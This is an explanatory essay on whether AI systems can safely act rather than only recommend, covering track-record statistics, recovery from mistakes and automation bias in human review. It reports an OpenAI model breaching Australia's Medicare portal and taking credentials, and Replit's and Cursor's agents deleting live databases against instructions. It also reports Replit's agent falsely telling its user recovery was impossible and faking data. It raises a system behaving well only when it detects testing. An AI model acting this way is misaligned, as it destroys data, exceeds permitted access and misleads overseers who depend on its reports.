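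*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on an engineering mailing list, asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars and calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that size is already in general use, so the evidence would come too late to help decide whether to release it.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes estimates in the billions of miles, including RAND's, for using a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for a run without failures.

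### Why more trials may not help

The rule of three assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same and that cases arrive at random. When these assumptions fail, a longer record isn't necessarily better evidence.

Updates can weaken the evidence from a track record. If a developer changes the hospital's system every month, each version makes only about 9,000 dose changes, too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 1 in 3,000. The old record may still be relevant if the update is small. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this can make the program. They also found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

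The hospital could instead rely on the developer's history of safe releases. If nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next release succeeds after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight safe releases would therefore give a 90% chance that the ninth is safe, which is far too low if one unsafe release could kill many people.

A long record can also include very few of the cases that matter. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare liver condition. Only about 300 of 300,000 flawless dose changes would be for these patients, so the error rate for them could still be as high as 1%. If the hospital then opened a children's ward, the system's record with adults might be of little use there.

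Attackers create a different problem because they choose their inputs. Suppose one phrase in a billion makes a prescription renewal system approve a drug it should refuse. Ordinary patients will almost certainly never type it, so the system could have a perfect record over millions of renewals. An attacker who finds the phrase can use it every time and tell others.

The system might also behave differently when it detects a test. While a doctor reviews every output, the system could receive clues that it is on trial, such as different instructions or a message each time she accepts a dose. It might be careful only when it sees those clues, either because it pursues a hidden goal or because its training happened to reward care only under review. In that case, even a million supervised decisions would provide no evidence about how it acts unsupervised.

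Once a system is allowed to act, random checks make it harder for the system to behave well only when checked, provided that nothing in its input reveals which decisions someone will check. But checks made after the system acts may come too late to prevent harm, and if someone had to check every action first, the system would still be a recommender.

### Waymo's record

Driverless cars now offer the best case that a track record can establish safety. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had 58).

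In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, checked an earlier part of the record. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, it found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin, the rate of reportable crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers, but that sample was small.

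Some critics think the comparison with human drivers makes the software look better than it is. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that human drivers include distracted people in old cars, while Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors and can brake automatically. Waymo says it is measuring how its cars affect existing traffic. That comparison is sensible for a city deciding whether to allow them, but it doesn't show that the software drives better than an alert person in an equally modern car.

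Waymo's record is still too short to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo doesn't have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of their threshold of 275 million miles.

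Injury crashes are much easier to measure because human drivers have so many of them. Kalra and Paddock said that a few million miles could be enough to show that a car is safe in terms of injuries. Waymo could build its record because each crash usually harms only a few people, and someone normally notices it at once. A system that controls a region's electricity can't collect evidence in the same way if each failure leaves millions of people without power.

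Waymo's record also covers only city streets, not motorways, and only places with little snow. IIHS warns that the federal data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies don't publish the driverless mileage needed to calculate their crash rates, and researchers had to sort through the crash reports by hand.

Waymo judges each software release beforehand with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by tests, that the risk is reasonable, rather than relying on its crash record alone. It then uses the crash data to check whether this process is working. This partly answers the problem of updates, because the record can increase confidence in how the company chooses releases. But the next release could still contain a fault that the process misses, and a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars.

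### Proof, simulation and narrow scope

A system may need a shorter track record if engineers can show in other ways that it is safe. One way is formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program always has a certain property. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only when engineers design the system to allow it.

Large neural networks don't have that kind of design, but engineers could put a small program between the network and the pharmacy to refuse any dose above a fixed maximum. They might be able to prove that the program never lets a larger dose through, whatever the network proposes. This protection doesn't depend on the network's record.

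A proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini note that this description may not match the real world. If a hospital sets the maximum dose for patients with healthy kidneys, for example, the program can work exactly as proved and still give too much to a patient with failing kidneys.

Simulation can produce trials much faster than real life. Butler and Finelli found an exception to their pessimistic result for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month would need only about 16 days of testing to meet the one-in-a-billion aircraft standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. They warned that this estimate is optimistic, since such systems usually take longer than that to process each input, and testers also have to check each answer.

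Computers have become much cheaper since then. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but says that other doubts now matter more, such as whether the simulator and the method of marking answers can be trusted. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator leaves out something that would make the system fail half the time in real use. The overall chance of failure in real use is then at least 1 in 200, even if the system has passed a billion simulated tests.

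Both methods work better when a system's scope is narrow. A system that only decides whether to close one valve has fewer possible inputs than one that runs the whole plant, so engineers can simulate more of them and may be able to prove more about the system. Littlewood and Strigini reject a single numerical limit for all software because some safety systems need only a few lines of code and others are as complicated as air traffic control. The evidence for a simple shutdown system could be strong even if the system almost never has to act, but it would come mainly from the system's design and testing.

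### Decisions that can produce a record

The table applies the rule of three to several kinds of decision. The frequencies and acceptable failure rates are invented, and the times assume that no failures occur and nobody changes the system.

| Decision | How often | Acceptable failure rate | Flawless decisions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing doses in 100 hospitals | 30,000 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 days |
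| Changing doses in one hospital | 300 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.7 years |
| Closing the main oxygen valve in 1,000 hospitals | 2,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 years |
| Making irreversible changes at one chemical plant | 10 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 years |
| Flooding a valley | 1 a year | 1 in 100 | 300 | 300 years |

Dose changes could produce a useful record if the hospitals can recognize errors and the system stays unchanged for long enough. The same is true of driving in a familiar city and of many prescription renewals. These decisions are frequent, and a single failure usually causes limited harm, so a good record as a recommender could justify a cautious trial in which the system acts.

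Decisions about oxygen valves, chemical plants and valleys come up too rarely to build a long enough track record. Combining the records of 1,000 chemical plants would cut the time needed from 300 years to less than four months, but only if the plants were similar enough for success at one to be evidence about another. If each has different pipes, chemicals and neighbours, the combined record may provide very little evidence about the next decision.

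An engineer who makes ten irreversible decisions a year can't demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 either. Opponents of a permanent limit can fairly ask why a machine should have to prove this when nobody asks her to. Without a long record, the system's good recommendations can't prove that it is safe enough to replace her, though that doesn't show it is worse than she is.

People may still decide to let the system act without that proof. Littlewood and Strigini say society could accept a less demanding standard, at least when a system first comes into use. They think society should openly treat this choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, instead of claiming that the technical evidence proves more than it does.

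## Whether recovery from a wrong action can be guaranteed

People can accept weaker proof that an AI system is safe if they can correct its mistakes. If they could undo every wrong action, there would be much less reason to bar some systems permanently from acting. Someone might still want a person to be accountable for each decision, but a hospital could learn how good its dosing system was by letting it act.

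Even if a company can't undo everything an agent does, it might recover from the agent's mistakes reliably enough to treat recovery as assured. That is plausible for records in a database with good backups, but much less plausible once an action has effects outside the company's own computers.

### Noticing, stopping and restoring

Recovery takes three steps. Someone has to notice the wrong action, stop it, and restore what it damaged. The first two determine how much harm the system does before it halts:

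damage before the halt = rate of damage × (time to notice + time to stop)

Suppose a hospital's system starts giving two patients an hour the wrong dose. If a pharmacist notices after three hours and needs another half hour to switch the system off, seven patients get a wrong dose. An instant off-switch would spare only one of them. AWS's promotion scheme has an emergency stop that usually takes effect within seconds, but the hospital would gain much more by noticing the error sooner. The scheme also mixes invented cases with known right answers into a small share of an agent's work, which gives operators a chance to spot a fault before a customer does.

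An opinion article on Mondaq argues that people can no longer follow the most advanced agents closely enough to step in, because these agents work too fast, handle too much data and deal with other organizations' agents. It recommends using software to monitor them and alert people. It also says that people can usually recover from a simple office agent's mistakes, even if only by making an embarrassing apology.

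All three steps have to succeed:

chance of full recovery = chance of noticing × chance of stopping in time, given noticing × chance of restoring everything, given both

If the three steps of recovery have a 95%, 95% and 90% chance of succeeding, the chance of full recovery is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%. Nearly one wrong action in five would leave lasting damage, even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

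Detecting a wrong action too late can prevent recovery. Suppose a hospital keeps daily copies of its records for 30 days. If a nurse notices a wrong entry within a week, the hospital can almost certainly restore the right one. If she notices after 40 days, every copy it still has contains the error.

Reliable recovery would greatly reduce the track record that a system needs, because

chance of unrepaired harm = chance of a wrong action × (1 − chance of full recovery)

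Suppose the hospital will accept unrepaired harm in 1 decision out of 100,000. With no way to recover, it needs about 300,000 flawless decisions to show that its system meets this limit. With an 81% chance of recovery, it needs about 56,000. With a 99.9% chance, it needs 300, or one day's decisions.

For recovery to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step can fail no more than about once in 3,000 attempts. Engineers can test restoration by repeatedly deleting and rebuilding a practice copy of a database. By the rule of three, about 9,000 rebuilds without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low. Such testing is better than waiting for catastrophes, but it cannot cover errors that nobody has thought of.

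### A breach noticed after 54 days

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. Early on June 19, Australian time, the model opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system.

The agent was an acting system because its tools let it write files on another organization's server, even though its assignment, to find and report a figure, was one for an observer.

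Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on September 15, 88 days after the breach.

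OpenAI found the breach only because its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, which led the company to review its earlier training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency's chance of learning about the breach therefore depended on the later attack and on OpenAI's willingness to report what it found.

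People can also notice an incident and get its extent wrong. An agency that believes nobody has taken its credentials, the passwords and keys that open its systems, has no urgent reason to change them. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to that statement, as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics.

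The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The agency can replace the credentials and move the data somewhere safer, but it can't undo the fact that the files were read. If they had been medical records, nothing the agency did afterward could have made them private again.

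OpenAI took 83 days to report the Medicare breach, but it has since become much faster at noticing breaches. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that it told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

Reviewing past actions is expensive, however. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using some 7,000 specialized chips. Few companies that use agents could afford a search on that scale.

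### Snapshots, staged release and compensation

Engineers have several ways to make recovery more likely. The simplest is a snapshot, a saved copy of a system at one moment. If an agent damages the records, engineers can restore them from the copy.

Restoring a system from a backup removes every legitimate change made since the backup was taken. A hospital that takes a snapshot each midnight and restores it at six in the evening loses 18 hours of test results and drug orders, unless it has also logged them elsewhere. If the hospital discovers the damage after a month, it may have to search for the wrong entries one by one, since restoring the old copy would discard a month of good ones.

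Staged release lowers the rate of damage. Engineers apply a change to a small share of cases, watch the results, and extend it if nothing goes wrong. If a hospital tries a new dosing rule on one ward out of fifty, a faulty rule harms patients at about a fiftieth of the rate. But the harm has to appear before the next stage for engineers to stop the rule from spreading. If the new dose damages the liver after three months and each stage lasts two weeks, the rule could reach many other wards before anyone notices. Some actions, such as closing the main oxygen valve, can't be tried on a small scale first.

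Snapshots work poorly for jobs that involve several organizations, because no single copy covers them all. The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for long jobs in *Sagas* (1987). They divide a job into steps, T1 to Tn, and pair each step with a compensating transaction that reverses its effect. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

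T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Suppose an agent is arranging a patient's transfer to another hospital. It reserves a bed, books an ambulance and emails the family. Then the doctor at the other hospital refuses the transfer. The agent sends the family a correction, cancels the ambulance and releases the bed, so both hospitals' records show no transfer.

A compensating transaction is a second action that makes up for the first as far as it can, but it doesn't undo what other people did in between. If an AI system books a patient into the wrong hospital and then cancels the booking, the family may already be driving there. Worse, the hospital may have turned away someone else who needed the bed.

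Putting the steps in the right order can prevent some of this harm. If the agent emails the family last, the refusal comes before anyone has set off. An agent could complete all the reversible steps by itself, then have a person decide whether to take the irreversible one. A permanent limit designed this way would apply only to that last step.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

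Lemkin announced the loss on July 18. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. He tried one anyway and wrote on July 19 that it had worked (The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025)).

The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's own documentation, a rollback reverses database changes. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that the agent had made up its answer, and that the company had fixed this by making the agent search the documentation.

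If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up data that he could still save. The agent that had caused the damage was also advising him on the repair, so its unreliability could prevent recovery too. He also complained that it had hidden faults by producing fake data and fake reports, which makes faults harder to detect. People need a way to check what happened and what they can restore without relying on the agent.

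In response to a failed recovery, Replit's chief executive promised better rollbacks and automatic separation of test databases from live ones. He also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. In this mode the agent can recommend changes but can't make them.

### One key to the data and its backups

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, had a similar loss on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The coding agent Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database, which was hosted on the cloud provider Railway.

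gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) relates that the company's founder, Jer Crane, publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Few people could have responded much faster, but a deletion that takes nine seconds is over before anyone can stop it. Everything then depended on restoration.

The recent backups disappeared with the database because Railway stored them in the same place. Crane said the newest copy he could recover was three months old, Information Age reported. PocketOS resumed work with that copy and rebuilt what it could from emails, payment records and calendars, according to heise's *AI agent deletes data*. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest.

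The customer had its data back by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). By Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway, the host, also keeps copies at another site in case of fires and hardware failures.

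The agent had used a key with access to everything in the account. Backups offer less protection when one key can delete them all. Suppose a hospital keeps a database and two backups, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If an agent holds a key that can delete all three, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of losing everything rises to about 1 in 1,000. Adding ten more backups under the same key would not lower it.

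The remedy is to keep at least one copy that can't be deleted with any key the agent can reach. Separate backups worked in an earlier failure that didn't involve AI, when Google Cloud deleted the data of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, even though the data was stored in more than one region. The fund recovered because it had backups elsewhere, though customers couldn't see their balances for a few weeks, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*.

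Those weeks matter because restoration also has to come in time. PocketOS got its data back after two or three days. For a car rental company, that delay means confused customers and perhaps some lost bookings. A hospital that lost its drug records for three days could give a patient a drug she is allergic to, and restoring the records on the fourth day would not help her.

Railway now waits 48 hours before making any deletion final. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Crane needed only minutes to cancel the deletion, and the delay would have given him two days.

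A waiting period before deletion is a good safeguard when somebody is watching. If an agent deletes a database on Friday evening and the wait is two days, the data is gone on Sunday evening, before most of the staff return. Exceptions can also defeat the safeguard. Abdelwahab, describing the code behind such delays, mentions that the function deletes at once if details such as the user's identity are missing. Railway may have changed this since, but it would be safer for such a function to refuse the deletion.

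Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, but two famous cases can't show that agents' deletions are usually reversible. According to heise, Crane pointed to other Cursor users who had lost data for good.

### What undo tools can't reach

Several companies sell or are building tools to undo agents' actions. Rubrik, a data security company, released a "rewind" feature in August 2025. It takes snapshots of systems Rubrik's software already monitors and can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. But Devvret Rishi, who manages Rubrik's AI business, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo.

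Other methods build a way to undo changes into the task itself. CJ Combs, a consultant, helped a cleaning company set up an agent that updates its job records. He later added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary store, where an employee can reverse a change that would overwrite a good record. Avinash Rajeev of the accounting firm PwC recommends leaving critical tasks to an ordinary script, which follows fixed steps and can save a file describing either the original state or the exact operation needed to reverse the change.

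All of these tools restore records. The table shows what they would leave behind after some other mistakes a hospital's agent might make.

| Wrong action | What people can restore | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a patient's allergy list | The earlier list, from a snapshot | The effects of any drug given in the meantime |
| Paying a fraudulent supplier | The hospital's accounts | The money, if the supplier has moved it |
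| Emailing a diagnosis to the wrong person | Nothing, though they can apologize | The patient's privacy |
| Publishing a password | Security, once they change the password | The secrecy of anything copied before then |
| Giving a fatal dose | The record of what happened | The patient's life |

In each case, undoing the action would depend on a person or organization that the hospital doesn't control. The bank may refuse to reverse a payment, and the stranger can't forget the diagnosis. Better undo tools would not change this, so they are unlikely to remove the case for limiting these actions. They can reduce how many actions need a limit, because some systems can delay an action before it takes effect. An email program that waits ten minutes before sending gives the user that long to cancel a mistaken message.

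The same reasoning applies to the water company that considered flooding a valley. Being able to drain the valley protects the town only if someone detects poison in the water and opens the drain before people drink it. The company shouldn't rely fully on the drain until it has tested that it can detect poison, open the drain, and do both in time.

### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by software built on the company's models. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, though Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

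The 0.8% share is small, but it represents about 8,000 actions in the sample. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and the same share are irreversible. If one irreversible action in 10,000 does serious harm, that will happen nearly 300 times a year.

Irreversible actions also add up within a task. If an agent takes 100 actions to finish a job, and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that the job includes at least one is

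1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

Real irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so the figure may be lower for most jobs and much higher for some.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Claude considered each call separately, so it could miss calls that are irreversible only in combination. For example, a deleted database can be restored from its backup, and a deleted backup can be remade from the database, but neither can be recovered if both are deleted. But some of the calls came from tests or simulations and had no real effects. It is also hard to tell from a single call what safeguards surround it. The deletion at PocketOS would have looked irreversible to anyone who didn't know about the copies at Railway's other site.

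Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their work. The share of irreversible actions could be higher in medicine or finance. The share also doesn't account for the stakes, so an email that offers a customer the wrong discount counts as much as one that reveals her diagnosis.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene when necessary, rather than require a person to approve every action. In Claude Code, its coding agent, newer users interrupted about 5% of the agent's turns and experienced users about 9%, which Anthropic reads as a sign of active monitoring. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument is sound for the 99.2% of actions that appear reversible. A user who interrupts a bad edit halfway has time to repair it, but interrupting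 the agent can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

A narrow limit looks affordable on the same figures. If people had to decide only the irreversible actions, they would handle 8 out of every 1,000, or 8,000 a day for the company with a million daily actions. At five minutes each, these decisions would occupy about 83 people for eight hours a day. That is a considerable expense, but perhaps a reasonable one for a company whose agents do that much work.

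Someone still has to identify those 8,000 actions before the agent takes them, and instructing the agent isn't enough. Lemkin's agent had been told to change nothing. Cursor's rules prohibited certain irreversible commands unless the user requested them, according to heise. After the deletion at PocketOS, the agent described deleting a database volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", according to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database*. Being able to classify the action correctly when asked hadn't stopped the agent from deleting the volume.

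A company that wants people to decide whether to take irreversible actions has to withhold the agent's permission to take them, using software that the agent can't change. That software will make mistakes too. If the company's agents attempted 8,000 irreversible actions a day and the software failed to recognize one in 20, the agents would still take 400 a day without a person deciding.

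## Whether human approval stops bad recommendations

If software blocks an agent from taking irreversible actions, the agent can only recommend them, and a person decides whether to take them. Unless the person's decisions change what happens, this is no safer than letting the agent act.

Suppose a hospital's system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 10 would be catastrophic. If the doctors who review them catch 40% of the catastrophic ones, six get through. Six catastrophes are better than ten, but many supporters of a permanent limit want it because they can't accept even one. The chance that the doctors catch all ten is

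0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. To have a 99% chance of catching all ten, they would need to catch 99.9% of such recommendations.

Whether the system should advise or act also depends largely on the catch rate, because that rate determines how much harm the hospital prevents by asking for human approval. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the advice and seeing whether people catch them.

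### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors who took part had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

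Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors didn't have to use the advice, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors given only sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for doctors given faulty advice in three of the six cases. The gap on those three cases alone was probably about twice as large. If so, doctors still got about 62% of them right, either because they rejected the advice or because they never looked at it. But half of their advice was wrong, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a doctor who sees one serious error a year. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is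 worse than none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, they were more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, up from 34%) but less likely to resist incorrect advice (35%, down from 92%).

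A hospital that looks only at reviewers' average scores can overlook the errors that human approval is meant to stop. When advice is usually right, people score well by accepting nearly all of it. A reviewer's average can therefore improve even if she approves every one of the few recommendations that are dangerously wrong.

Average performance doesn't always improve much, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it but took longer. In a third, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Neither of these later trials found that doctors with AI clearly did better than AI alone. All three trials scored performance across whole cases, so they don't show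 how many dangerous recommendations a doctor would stop. But they make it hard to assume that a person's approval adds accuracy.

### Cognitive surrender

Doctors can at least weigh the advice against their medical training. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people on puzzles that need no special knowledge but have a tempting wrong answer. A well-known puzzle of this type asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

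In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

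People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person accepts the machine's answer and stops reasoning about the problem. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. A reviewer who defers to an AI system in this way is unlikely to notice.

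The 80% figure exaggerates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the bad advice's effect, though it is still large for advice people were free to ignore.

A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. Among regular users of the chatbot, accuracy on questions it got wrong was 20.4% without the time limit and 12.1% with it. In a third experiment, people were paid for right answers and got feedback after each answer. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice instead of 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. So under better conditions, people can reject faulty advice about twice as often and still accept most of it.

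### Pathologists at the microscope

Specialists working in their own field seem to resist bad advice better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, a pathologist did harm by adopting the model's wrong answer. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have reached a wrong diagnosis on their own in some of those cases.

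In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the other. This corrected an error in 29 assessments and overturned a correct judgement in 38, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make experts give up correct judgements more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further off.

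Someone reviewing an AI's recommendation often has only the recommendation and the system's reasons for it, whereas a pathologist has independent evidence because she can look at the tissue herself. Reviewers also have other work to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which explained automation bias largely by how people divide their attention. If a system is nearly always right, checking it rarely finds an error, so people attend to something else. This suggests a hospital can't remove automation bias just by hiring conscientious reviewers.

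### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can ask for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Approval rates this high may be reasonable, since most of the requests are probably harmless, but they don't show whether people refuse the harmful ones. Suppose two programmers each receive 10,000 requests, 10 of them catastrophic, and each refuses 300, for an approval rate of 97%. One refuses all 10 catastrophic requests and 290 harmless ones. The other refuses requests at random and, on average, stops 0.3 of the 10 catastrophic ones.

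Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission request so that it showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

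At a catch rate of 13.6%, eight or nine of the ten catastrophic requests would get through. People doing careful work may catch more, because the testers were using a practice environment, had no project of their own to lose, and didn't know that the researchers were watching for refusals. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to report that people do badly. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

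Many users had already removed the approval step, at least in part. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. An organization may therefore believe that a person approves each action when that person made a single decision months ago to allow them.

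The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. But it does suggest that people read a plan before they answer.

### Losing the skill to object

A reviewer can catch an error only if she knows what the right answer would look like. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators' skills decay as an automated system becomes more capable, leaving them less able to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom had earlier proposed banning fully autonomous agents, apply this idea to AI in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities needed to oversee it.

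Suppose a hospital's system makes 300 dose recommendations a day, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and ten doctors share the reviewing equally. Each doctor will see a dangerous recommendation about once every 11 months. If developers make the system ten times safer, each doctor will see one about every nine years. The doctors are there to catch dangerous recommendations, but they will have almost no practice at it, and they will no longer work out doses themselves.

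Medicine offers some direct evidence. Shaw and Nave report that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI's recommendations during endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a camera) can become worse at diagnosis when they work without it, citing Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Much of the other evidence that Mitchell and colleagues present is weaker, such as programmers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows how many errors a reviewer would miss.

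Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting to agents is harder.

Loss of skill is a bigger problem for a permanent limit than for a temporary one. A hospital that keeps its system as a recommender for three years will have reviewers who learned to set doses before it arrived, but under a permanent limit those doctors will retire, and their successors may never have worked without advice. As an invented example, suppose reviewers catch 70% of dangerous recommendations at first, and that the rate falls by a tenth of its value each year. They would catch 41% after five years and 24% after ten. Anyone who defends a permanent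 limit by pointing to today's reviewers is assuming that the decline is close to zero.

### Advice that persuades

Reviewers can fail to notice a recommender's errors, and the recommender's output can also include arguments for them. For example, Replit's coding agent gave Jason Lemkin the false information that he couldn't restore his database.

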